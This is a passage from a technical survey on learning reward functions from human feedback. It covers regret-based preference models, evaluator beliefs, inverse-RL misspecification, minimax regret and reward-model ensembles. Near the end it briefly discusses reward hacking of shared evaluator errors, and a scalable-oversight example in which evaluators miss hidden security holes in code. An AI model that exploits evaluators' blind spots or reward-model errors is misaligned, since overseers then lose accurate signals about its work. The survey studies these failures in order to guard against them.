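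The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of 57% and the summed-reward model 54%, so neither did much better than chance. When trained on 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often. With 181 or more, both models always did, though Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model.

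Regret also makes hard constraints more informative. If people never err and compare every possible pair of clips, their regret-based answers reveal which actions are optimal, since those actions have zero regret and all others have more. Error-free comparisons of summed reward can't always do this. However, the regret model assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour. The learner also has to work out the best behaviour under a candidate reward function before it can check that function against a comparison.

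The two models agree when both clips start at the same point and run to the end of the task, at least if outcomes aren't random. The choice between the models doesn't affect the running example, because the person compares finished answers to the same question. It matters more when people judge partial work by a system that acts over many steps.

### What people expect the machine to do

The regret model also assumes that people imagine the machine acting perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) proposes that people instead imagine a machine with the abilities they think it has. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better only if the car drives well, so a preference for it may show confidence in the car's driving rather than a desire to arrive sooner.

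They tested this with simulated driving clips. One group first watched a video of the car driving safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After filtering, each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

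The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the difference presumably came from people's beliefs about the car rather than their values. A learner that ignores those beliefs would infer different rewards from the two groups.

Dandekar and colleagues also ask what people should believe about the agent. In a simple setting with error-free comparisons of single steps, they prove that if a person misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor. With g = 0.9, this limit is ten times the misjudgement. Their simulations, in a grid with cliffs, gave mixed results. When the agent acted at random 50% of the time, training on preferences from a simulated person who expected the randomness led to an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 when the person expected perfect play. When it acted at random 10% of the time, expecting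 perfect play worked better, with an average score of 3.1 compared with 1.5.

### Changing how people answer

Engineers can also try to make the assumption true. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which they revised in 2026, used the same kind of delivery game to steer people towards summed reward or towards regret. They showed some people the relevant number for each route, trained others to calculate it, and for others only changed the question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage summed reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret. The table shows whether people's answers moved significantly towards the intended model:

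| Method | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | yes | yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | yes | no |
| Changing the question | 9 | yes | no |

Showing people the number isn't practical, because the engineer would already need to know the target reward. Training people is practical, but those who had learned to calculate regret in one game didn't apply it in another, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect they were tired. In that second game, untrained people's answers still fitted regret better than the trained people's answers fitted summed reward.

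Answers that fitted the assumed model more closely usually led to better learned rewards. But in the original game, people trained to compare summed reward gave answers that fitted that model well, and the learner still did worse with their answers than with those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity left by summed-reward comparisons. An engineer should therefore choose a way of answering that is both informative and easy to follow.

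Annotators may also be choosing their answers to influence what the machine learns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they thought the answers would train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Such answers show what people want the machine to learn, which may differ from what they would choose themselves.

### When a wrong model of the demonstrator is harmless

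Demonstrations need a model of the person too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in that model do no harm. Let g be the rule that actually turns a person's reward function into behaviour, and f the rule that the learner assumes. The learner observes g(r*), where r* is the target reward, and looks for a reward function r with f(r) = g(r*). They call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

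1. Whatever the target is, every r that the learner could find in this way is equivalent to it.
2. Any behaviour that g can produce is possible under f.
3. The learner would also find an equivalent reward function if f were correct.
4. f and g are different.

"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors about the person are harmless in each sense:

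| Assumed demonstrator | Optimal behaviour still right | Full ranking still right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | no errors | no errors |
| Noisily rational | any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | only a wrong β |

A learner that assumes a perfect demonstrator treats every slip as evidence about what the person wants, so any error can mislead it. A learner that assumes a noisily rational demonstrator is much more robust if it only needs to find the optimal behaviour, because the exact formula for the noise doesn't matter as long as the most common actions are the best ones. That condition is an inequality, so here the exact-target reading needs no more than a fairly weak constraint would.

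This tolerance disappears if the learner is wrong about how the person discounts the future or how the environment works. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that for all the standard models, any error, however small, in the discount factor or in the probabilities of an action's results can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more.

The robot with two rooms shows how this can happen. The person's discount factor is 0.51, but the learner assumes 0.5. The person goes from the hall to the kitchen and stays there. Both reward functions in this table fit that behaviour under the learner's assumption:

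| Step | Target reward | Another reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 1 | 1 |
| Move to the kitchen | 0 | 500 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 3 | −497 |
| Move to the hall | 0 | −1,000 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, going to the kitchen and staying there is worth 3 under both reward functions, and staying in the hall is worth 2. With the person's actual factor of 0.51, the kitchen plan is worth −17 under the other reward function and staying in the hall is worth 2, so a robot that maximises that function never leaves the hall.

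A small error about the environment can do similar damage. As before, a learner that thinks the kitchen door sticks half the time can't rule out a large reward for getting through and an equal penalty for failing, because it expects them to cancel out. If these are worth 10,000 and −10,000 but the door sticks only 49% of the time, each attempt earns 200 on average.

These are worst cases, and they require enormous rewards, which an engineer could exclude from the reward class. In both examples the target reward is still in the feasible set, so the harm comes from picking the wrong reward from that set. But a wrong discount factor can also remove the target. If staying in the kitchen were worth 1.98 per step instead of 3, the person would still go there. With their discount factor of 0.51, the kitchen is worth 2.06 and the hall 2.04. The learner, using 0.5, calculates 1.98 for the kitchen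 and 2 for the hall, and rejects the target because the person's behaviour isn't optimal under it. A constraint that lets the demonstrator fall short of optimal by 0.02 would keep the target.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small changes in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the learned reward. However, their proof relies on people who hardly care what happens. Such a person behaves almost identically under a reward function and its exact opposite, so a tiny error in the observed behaviour can make the learner confuse the two. Skalse and Abate consider such people unlikely.

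### What a wider constraint costs

The natural reply to the objection is to widen each constraint until the assumption behind it is safe. For comparisons, the learner can assume only that the preferred answer is at most e worse than the other. For the running example, including the mistaken preference for H, this gives:

| e | A over B | D over C | H over D | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | w ≥ 0.6 | w ≤ 0.714 | w ≤ 0.25 | none |
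| 0.05 | w ≥ 0.55 | w ≤ 0.786 | w ≤ 0.375 | none |
| 0.1 | w ≥ 0.5 | w ≤ 0.857 | w ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 only |
| 0.2 | w ≥ 0.4 | w ≤ 1 | w ≤ 0.75 | 0.4 to 0.75 |

The true weight of 0.7 remains possible only if e is at least 0.18. At e = 0.2, the interval of possible weights is three times as wide as it was before the person saw H, and it no longer shows whether A is better than B.

The learner also can't find a safe value of e by choosing the smallest one that makes the answers consistent. That value is 0.1, which leaves 0.5 as the only possible weight. This result is wrong but looks precise, so the engineer can't tell that an assumption is false, as an empty set would show. The engineer has to find out some other way how badly people misjudge answers, for example by having experts check a sample.

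Widening every constraint is also wasteful when only one of them is wrong. The person judged A, B, C and D correctly and was mistaken only about H. If the learner knew that the person had credited H with an accuracy of 0.9, it could calculate the difference that the person perceived:

0.1w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1

This is positive for every w, so the preference for H does not rule out any value of w, and the interval remains 0.6 to 0.714.

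### Modelling what the evaluator believes

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory. It describes each behaviour by the strengths of its features, such as whether a piece of code works and whether it contains a security hole. The target reward is a weighted sum of the true strengths. The person's feedback is a sum with the same weights, applied to the strengths the person believes are present. For simplicity, the theory assumes people can report this sum as a number.

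A small version of their coding example shows what the learner gains. Let working code be worth a and a security hole be worth b, where the true values are a = 2 and b = −5. All three programs work:

| Program | Security hole | Evaluator sees a hole? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | none | no | 2 |
| Q | well hidden | no | 2 |
| R | obvious | yes | −3 |

Suppose the evaluator has rated only P and Q. A learner that assumes the evaluator sees everything gets a = 2 from P and a + b = 2 from Q, so it concludes that b = 0 and that security holes are harmless. A learner with the correct belief model gets a = 2 from both ratings and learns nothing about b. It can't rule out a reward function that rewards security holes, but the true one also remains possible.

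The rating of R gives the learner with the belief model a + b = −3, so it can infer that b = −5. It can also correct the evaluator, because it can work out that Q is worth −3, not 2. The learner that ignores beliefs has two contradictory equations for a + b. If it minimises the squared error, it estimates b = −2.5, half the true penalty.

Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity vanishes whenever the true feature strengths of each possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the strengths the evaluator believed the rated examples had. Here, Q really works and has a hole, which is what the evaluator believed about R. So an evaluator has to spot some holes, but not all of them.

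Prior knowledge can make up for missing ratings. In another example, a learner uses a child's ratings of four stories to work out the weight she gives to each of four features, including scariness and moral lessons. Three ratings are enough if the learner already knows that the child's weight for moral lessons is the negative of her weight for scariness.

The belief model can also be wrong, and even a small error can matter a lot. Suppose the evaluator has again rated only P and Q and did not notice the hole in Q, but the learner thinks the hole registered at 1% of its full strength. The learner's equations are a = 2 and a + 0.01b = 2, so it again wrongly concludes that b = 0. With a correct belief model, both equations would be a = 2, and b would remain unknown.

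### Covering the true belief model

Nobody can write down exactly which features an evaluator cares about, so Lang and Forré require only that the belief model cover the true one. It does so if, for any weights the person might have, the model has weights that give every behaviour the same value and predict the same feedback. They prove that if a covering model has no ambiguity, every set of weights that fits the feedback also gives the correct values.

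For example, the evaluator may think only of "security holes", while the learner's model has separate features for leaked passwords and memory errors. The learner's model can reproduce the evaluator's values by giving both features a weight of −5. It therefore covers the true model, as long as it also correctly represents which holes the evaluator notices.

But a more detailed model needs more feedback. If R leaks passwords, its rating gives no information about memory errors, so the evaluator also has to rate a program with an obvious memory error. Lang and Forré prove that a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. In their example, an evaluator watches from below as a robot hand presses a button, and can't tell some arrangements of hand and button from their mirror images. If the model gives each arrangement a separate reward, the feedback can't rule out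 a reward of 1 for one arrangement and −1 for its mirror image, because the two cancel out in the evaluator's expectations. Requiring equal rewards for mirror images removes the ambiguity.

Lang and Forré propose a practical method that uses a capable AI model's internal representations as the features. One version of the model would represent what really happened, and another, perhaps prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, would represent what the evaluator believes. They haven't tested this matching of beliefs and call it the most speculative part of their proposal. It is difficult because the second version has to miss whatever the evaluator misses, and a prompt may change what the model writes about program Q without removing the hidden hole from its internal representation.

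## Choosing an action when several rewards survive

Even with a correct model of the person, feedback is usually consistent with several reward functions, and a system still has to act. When the best answer differs between them, the constraints alone are not enough to choose one, because they only determine which reward functions are possible.

In the running example, the comparisons have left the weight w between 0.6 and 5/7 (about 0.714). Suppose the system now has to choose between two new answers, G with scores (0.9, 0.4) and H with scores (0.6, 0.95). (This H is not the misleading answer from the previous section.) Their rewards are

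r(G) = 0.4 + 0.5w

r(H) = 0.95 − 0.35w

The two answers tie at w = 0.647. H is better below that and G is better above it, and both cases are possible.

### Four rules for one choice

The simplest rule is to take any surviving reward function and treat it as the true one. A learner that uses w = 0.61 picks H, which loses 0.057 if the true weight is 5/7, while a learner that uses w = 0.7 picks G. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most popular methods of reward learning work like this, with the optimiser determining which surviving reward is used. They object that nothing ensures the resulting choice is good, and that these methods don't estimate how much it could lose.

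Another rule is to average over the surviving rewards. The rewards here are linear in w, so this is the same as using the average weight. If all weights in the interval are equally likely, the average weight is 0.657, and G scores highest by 0.009.

Minimax regret needs no probabilities. The regret of an answer under a given weight is how far it falls short of the best available answer under that weight, and the rule is to choose the answer whose largest regret is smallest. In this example the largest regret is always at one end of the interval:

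| Choice | Reward if w = 0.6 | Reward if w = 5/7 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.700 | 0.757 | 0.040 |
| H | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.057 |
| H 41% of the time, otherwise G | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.024 |

The rule picks G, but randomising between G and H gives a lower worst-case expected regret. If the system returns H with probability p, its expected regret is 0.057p at one end of the interval and 0.04(1 − p) at the other. These are equal when p is 0.41, where both are about 0.024. That figure is an average, so a person who asks only once may still get the answer that is 0.057 worse.

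The fourth rule is to ask for more feedback. If the person truthfully says which of G and H they prefer, the regret falls to zero.

Much of the work on robust planning uses methods that maximise the worst-case reward instead of minimising the worst regret. That criterion can't separate G from H, since each is worth 0.700 at worst. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue for regret because it penalises a policy only where some other policy would do better under the same reward function. Regret also doesn't depend on added constants, which feedback often leaves open. If one surviving reward function gave every answer an extra 5 points, no regret would change, but the worst-case reward might. Regret does depend on scale, so an engineer has to fix the units before comparing regrets under different reward functions. The running example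 fixes them by making the two weights add up to 1.

### How uninformative is the feedback?

Lazzati and Metelli extend the minimax rule to other uses of a reward. They describe a problem by its feedback and its application, which is what the engineer wants to do with the reward. An application consists of a set of possible outputs x and a loss L(r, x), the cost of output x if r is the target reward. The learner should return the x that minimises

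the largest value of L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set

The paper calls this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application. The two comparisons have an uninformativeness of 0.04 for choosing between G and H, or 0.024 if the system may randomise. Their uninformativeness is zero for choosing among A, B, C and D, because D is best throughout the interval. It is 0.057, half the width of the interval, for estimating w.

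An engineer can always make this number smaller by assuming more, for instance that a demonstrator is optimal rather than nearly optimal. Lazzati and Metelli accept this if the assumption is realistic, but the number doesn't include the harm caused if the assumption is false.

When the output is itself a reward function, the minimax choice is the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, the point whose greatest distance from any member of the set is smallest. In the running example, that is w = 0.657. But the centre can lie outside the feasible set. Suppose one surviving reward function gives three answers 1, 0 and 0.5, another gives them 0, 1 and 0.5, and the rest are mixtures of these two. No surviving reward function ranks the third answer above both of the others. Yet a system that maximises a surviving reward function can return the first answer when it is worth 0 and the second is worth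 1. The best reward function to give a planner may therefore be one that ranks the third answer highest. The feedback rules this out as the person's reward function, but using it never loses more than 0.5.

Choosing the centre instead of an arbitrary survivor can at most halve the worst-case error if the loss behaves like an ordinary distance (symmetric, and with no shortcuts through a third point). With straight-line distance, it always cuts that error by at least 29%. With regret, there is no such limit on the improvement. For example, an optimal demonstration is compatible with a reward function that scores everything equally, and a planner that picks this function may do anything. A planner that instead uses a reward function under which only the demonstrated policy is best has zero regret under every survivor, at least in the same environment.

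### Rob-ReL

Lazzati and Metelli give an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how much better one policy is than another under the target reward. It accepts near-optimal demonstrations and hard comparisons of single runs or whole policies. If the difference between the two policies ranges from m to M over the feasible set, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint (M + m)/2, which is wrong by at most (M − m)/2. For G and H, the difference r(G) − r(H) ranges from −0.040 to 0.057, so the estimate is 0.009, with an error of at most 0.049.

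The work lies in finding m and M:

1. From recorded runs, estimate how often each policy takes each action in each situation. Explore the environments in which people gave demonstrations, to learn how they respond to actions.
2. Start with a reward of zero everywhere. Repeatedly change it a little, so as to lower the difference between the policies plus a penalty for each constraint it breaks. After each change, raise the penalties on constraints that it still breaks and relax the others.
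3. Average the rewards from all these steps, and compute m from the average.
4. Do the same in the opposite direction to find M. Return the midpoint and half the gap.

Both searches are convex problems, so they can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error of the estimate is at most the true uninformativeness plus ε, and the algorithm's estimate of the uninformativeness is within ε of the true value. The data needed grow polynomially with the numbers of situations, actions and steps, and in proportion to 1/(ε²ξ²), where ξ is the margin by which at least one reward function must satisfy every constraint. Halving ξ quadruples the data needed, so feedback that is barely consistent needs a lot of data. The guarantee doesn't cover contradictory feedback.

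In a small experiment, a simulated person, Alice, drives for five steps on a three-lane road and values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner, Rob-ReL, has only one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of runs. From these it must estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true value is 0.39. Rob-ReL found that the feedback allowed values from −0.62 to 1.02 and returned 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary surviving reward would have had a worst-case error of 1.64.

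The estimate was off by only 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback aren't enough to tell which policy Alice prefers. The experiment also used exact values for the policies and the environment, so it didn't test step 1. Rob-ReL offers no method for finding the best policy, which is much harder than estimating the difference between two given policies.

### Where minimax regret goes wrong

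The rule depends only on the extremes of the feasible set, so it is sensitive to the reward class the engineer started with. If the class had stopped at w = 0.68, H's worst-case regret would have been 0.028 and the rule would have selected H. If the true weight is 0.7, H's regret is 0.045, which is higher than that calculated worst case.

A wide class causes the opposite problem. Suppose the engineer adds a third feature, warmth, with an unknown weight between −0.2 and 0.2. G is warm (1) and H is not (0), but A, B, C and D were all equally warm, so the comparisons provide no information about this weight. G's worst regret rises from 0.04 to 0.24, and H's to 0.257. The best mixture now returns H 48% of the time, which nearly eliminates the earlier mild preference for G.

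Minimax regret can also change its choice between two options when a third appears. Suppose there are two surviving reward functions:

| Option | First reward | Second reward | Worst regret without Z | Worst regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Y | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 7 | 0 | – | 6 |

The rule picks X when Z is unavailable and Y when Z is available, even though it never picks Z. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, a 2026 paper on sequences of treatment decisions, rejects minimax regret for the related reason that it makes the evaluation of each plan depend on the value of every other plan. The paper instead maximises the worst-case value, which a program can compute in its setting one step at a time, working backwards from the end.

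Regret doesn't break up into steps in this way, because the same reward function has to apply at every step. Regan and Boutilier therefore use a search that takes more computation. A program finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions, then looks for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret. It adds that function to the list and repeats until it can't find one that gives the policy more regret than those already listed. Finding each new reward function requires a yes-or-no variable for every action in every situation, so the exact method works only for small problems. A simplified version was much faster, and its average error in minimax regret was well under 10%.

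### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would object that the rule gives a far-fetched reward function the same importance as a likely one. If the engineer thinks a warmth weight of 0.2 or −0.2 has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, it should hardly affect the choice. The Bayesian gives each reward function a prior probability, updates it on the feedback and maximises expected reward. This avoids the problem with Z, since the expected rewards of X and Y don't depend on what else is available.

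Information is also worth different amounts under the two approaches. With a uniform prior over the interval, G's expected regret is 0.008, because there is a 41% chance that H is better and the average loss in that case is 0.02. A Bayesian would therefore give up at most 0.008 of reward to find out which answer the person prefers, while someone who insists on a guarantee might give up as much as 0.04.

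But the choice of prior can change which action the Bayesian picks. A prior that falls steadily from its peak at w = 0.6 to zero at 5/7 has an average of 0.638, which is below the tie at 0.647, so the Bayesian picks H. Both comparisons are equally compatible with this prior and the uniform one. A uniform prior isn't neutral either, because it depends on which quantity is used to describe the person. After only the first comparison, w could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, and a uniform prior over w gives an average of 0.8. One could also describe the person by the ratio w/(1 − w), the number of points of brevity they would give up for a point of accuracy. That ratio has no upper limit, so no uniform prior over it exists.

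Lazzati and Metelli choose the worst case because they have only a set of rewards, with no distribution over them. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* argues more strongly against a subjective prior, because it brings back the kind of assumption that the set was meant to avoid. But the set also rests on an assumption, since leaving a reward function out of the initial class amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero. *PAGAR* (2023), which presents a method for imitating demonstrators by minimax regret, connects the worst-case and prior-based approaches by showing that minimax regret is equivalent to averaging over reward functions with probabilities that depend on the policy under evaluation. In practice, a prior is better when the engineer has evidence about what people usually want, such as the fitted weights of earlier users, and the worst case is safer when the prior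 would be a guess.

### Hedging in language models

No one can list every reward function consistent with the preference data used to train a language model, so engineers often train several reward models on that data and treat them as a sample of those functions. They then have to combine several scores for each answer, commonly by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the scores.

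Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

combined score = −τ × ln(average of exp(−score/τ))

The formula gives the result of a game in which an opponent can shift probability towards the reward models with the lowest scores, but incurs a penalty scaled by τ. When τ is very large, the opponent does nothing and the formula gives the mean score. When τ is close to zero, it gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ.

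Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 1.6 and the variance 0.64:

| τ | Full formula | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −1.60 |

In the last row, the penalty pushes the score below every reward model's score, which no opponent could do. The shortcut is a poor fit for these scores because two of the ten differ from the rest, so the distribution looks nothing like a bell curve. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate more than the mean and variance.

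Taking the minimum separately for each answer is also more pessimistic than any single surviving reward function. It scores G with w = 0.6 and H with w = 5/7, giving both 0.700, although no person has both weights. A system that returns H 59% of the time and G otherwise earns 0.724 whatever the weight is, but the separate minimums don't show this. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a minimum of this kind to make direct preference optimization more cautious.

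Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply minimax regret itself. They start from one reward model and assume that its errors on all the possible answers to a prompt add up to at most δ. Suppose there are two answers, with scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The table shows how often each criterion returns the one with the lower score:

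| δ | Worst-case reward | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% |

As δ grows, maximising the worst-case reward switches abruptly from trusting the reward model fully to ignoring its ranking. Minimising regret makes this change gradually, but for a very large δ it also splits probability evenly among all possible answers, so a language model would produce gibberish.

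Computing minimax regret is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the model can adjust its answers to each prompt independently, which gives the exact solution a simple form. In training, their method adds a bonus to the reward, mainly for answers that score well but the model rarely gives, and lets δ grow as the model drifts from its starting point.

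A separate "gold" reward model, standing in for people, scored the results. The regret method's gold reward peaked at 1.43 during training. GRPO and PPO, two standard algorithms that don't hedge, peaked at 1.27 and 1.20, and the worst-case reward method peaked at only 0.79. So hedging against the wrong quantity was much worse than not hedging. However, an engineer without a gold reward model can't see when training has reached its peak.

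Over-caution can also come from the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to be pessimistic and drops the penalty. The resulting policies drifted far from the starting model and were still good, which suggests that the penalty normally rules out good policies along with bad ones.

None of this helps with errors that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an ensemble can't detect such errors from its own scores. If every model overrates confident answers by the same amount, their scores match those that perfect models would give if confident answers really were that much better. In constraint terms, the target lies outside the sampled set, so a guarantee over that set doesn't cover it. Models trained on the same data tend to make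 the same mistakes. In one of the paper's tests, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and the ensemble chose one. The ensemble chose a correct solution for 12 problems when it used the mean, and for 13 when it used either the minimum or the variance penalty. The single model that had looked best beforehand chose a correct solution for 9, and a perfect judge would have done so for 44. The differences between the combination rules could easily be due to chance. Using five models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 points on average, so using several models mattered more than how they were combined. But only 3% of the language model's solutions were correct, and a stronger model might give a different result.

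### Asking the question that matters

When the worst-case loss is too large, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback. They would choose the question that guarantees the largest fall in uninformativeness, whatever the answer. Asking the person to compare G and H reduces the worst regret from 0.04 to zero. Asking about a pair that ties at 0.657 halves the interval for w, but if the answer puts w below 0.657, the best choice, H, can still lose 0.009.

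So the question that removes the most reward functions is not always the most useful. Regan and Boutilier tested this on random planning problems with 50 rewards, each known only to lie within some range. Each question was whether a particular reward was above the middle of its range, which an engineer can present as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. They compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. One was to always pick the reward with the widest range. The other was to give more weight to rewards often collected by the current minimax policy or by the policy that would most outperform it.

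The second strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. When questioning ended, the ranges still had 68% of their original total width. Asking about the widest range shrank them to 16% but reduced regret more slowly. On a larger problem, sharing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. Those questions covered only 12% of the 900 combinations of situation and action, whereas the same strategy based on worst-case reward covered 68%. A program answered all the questions truthfully.
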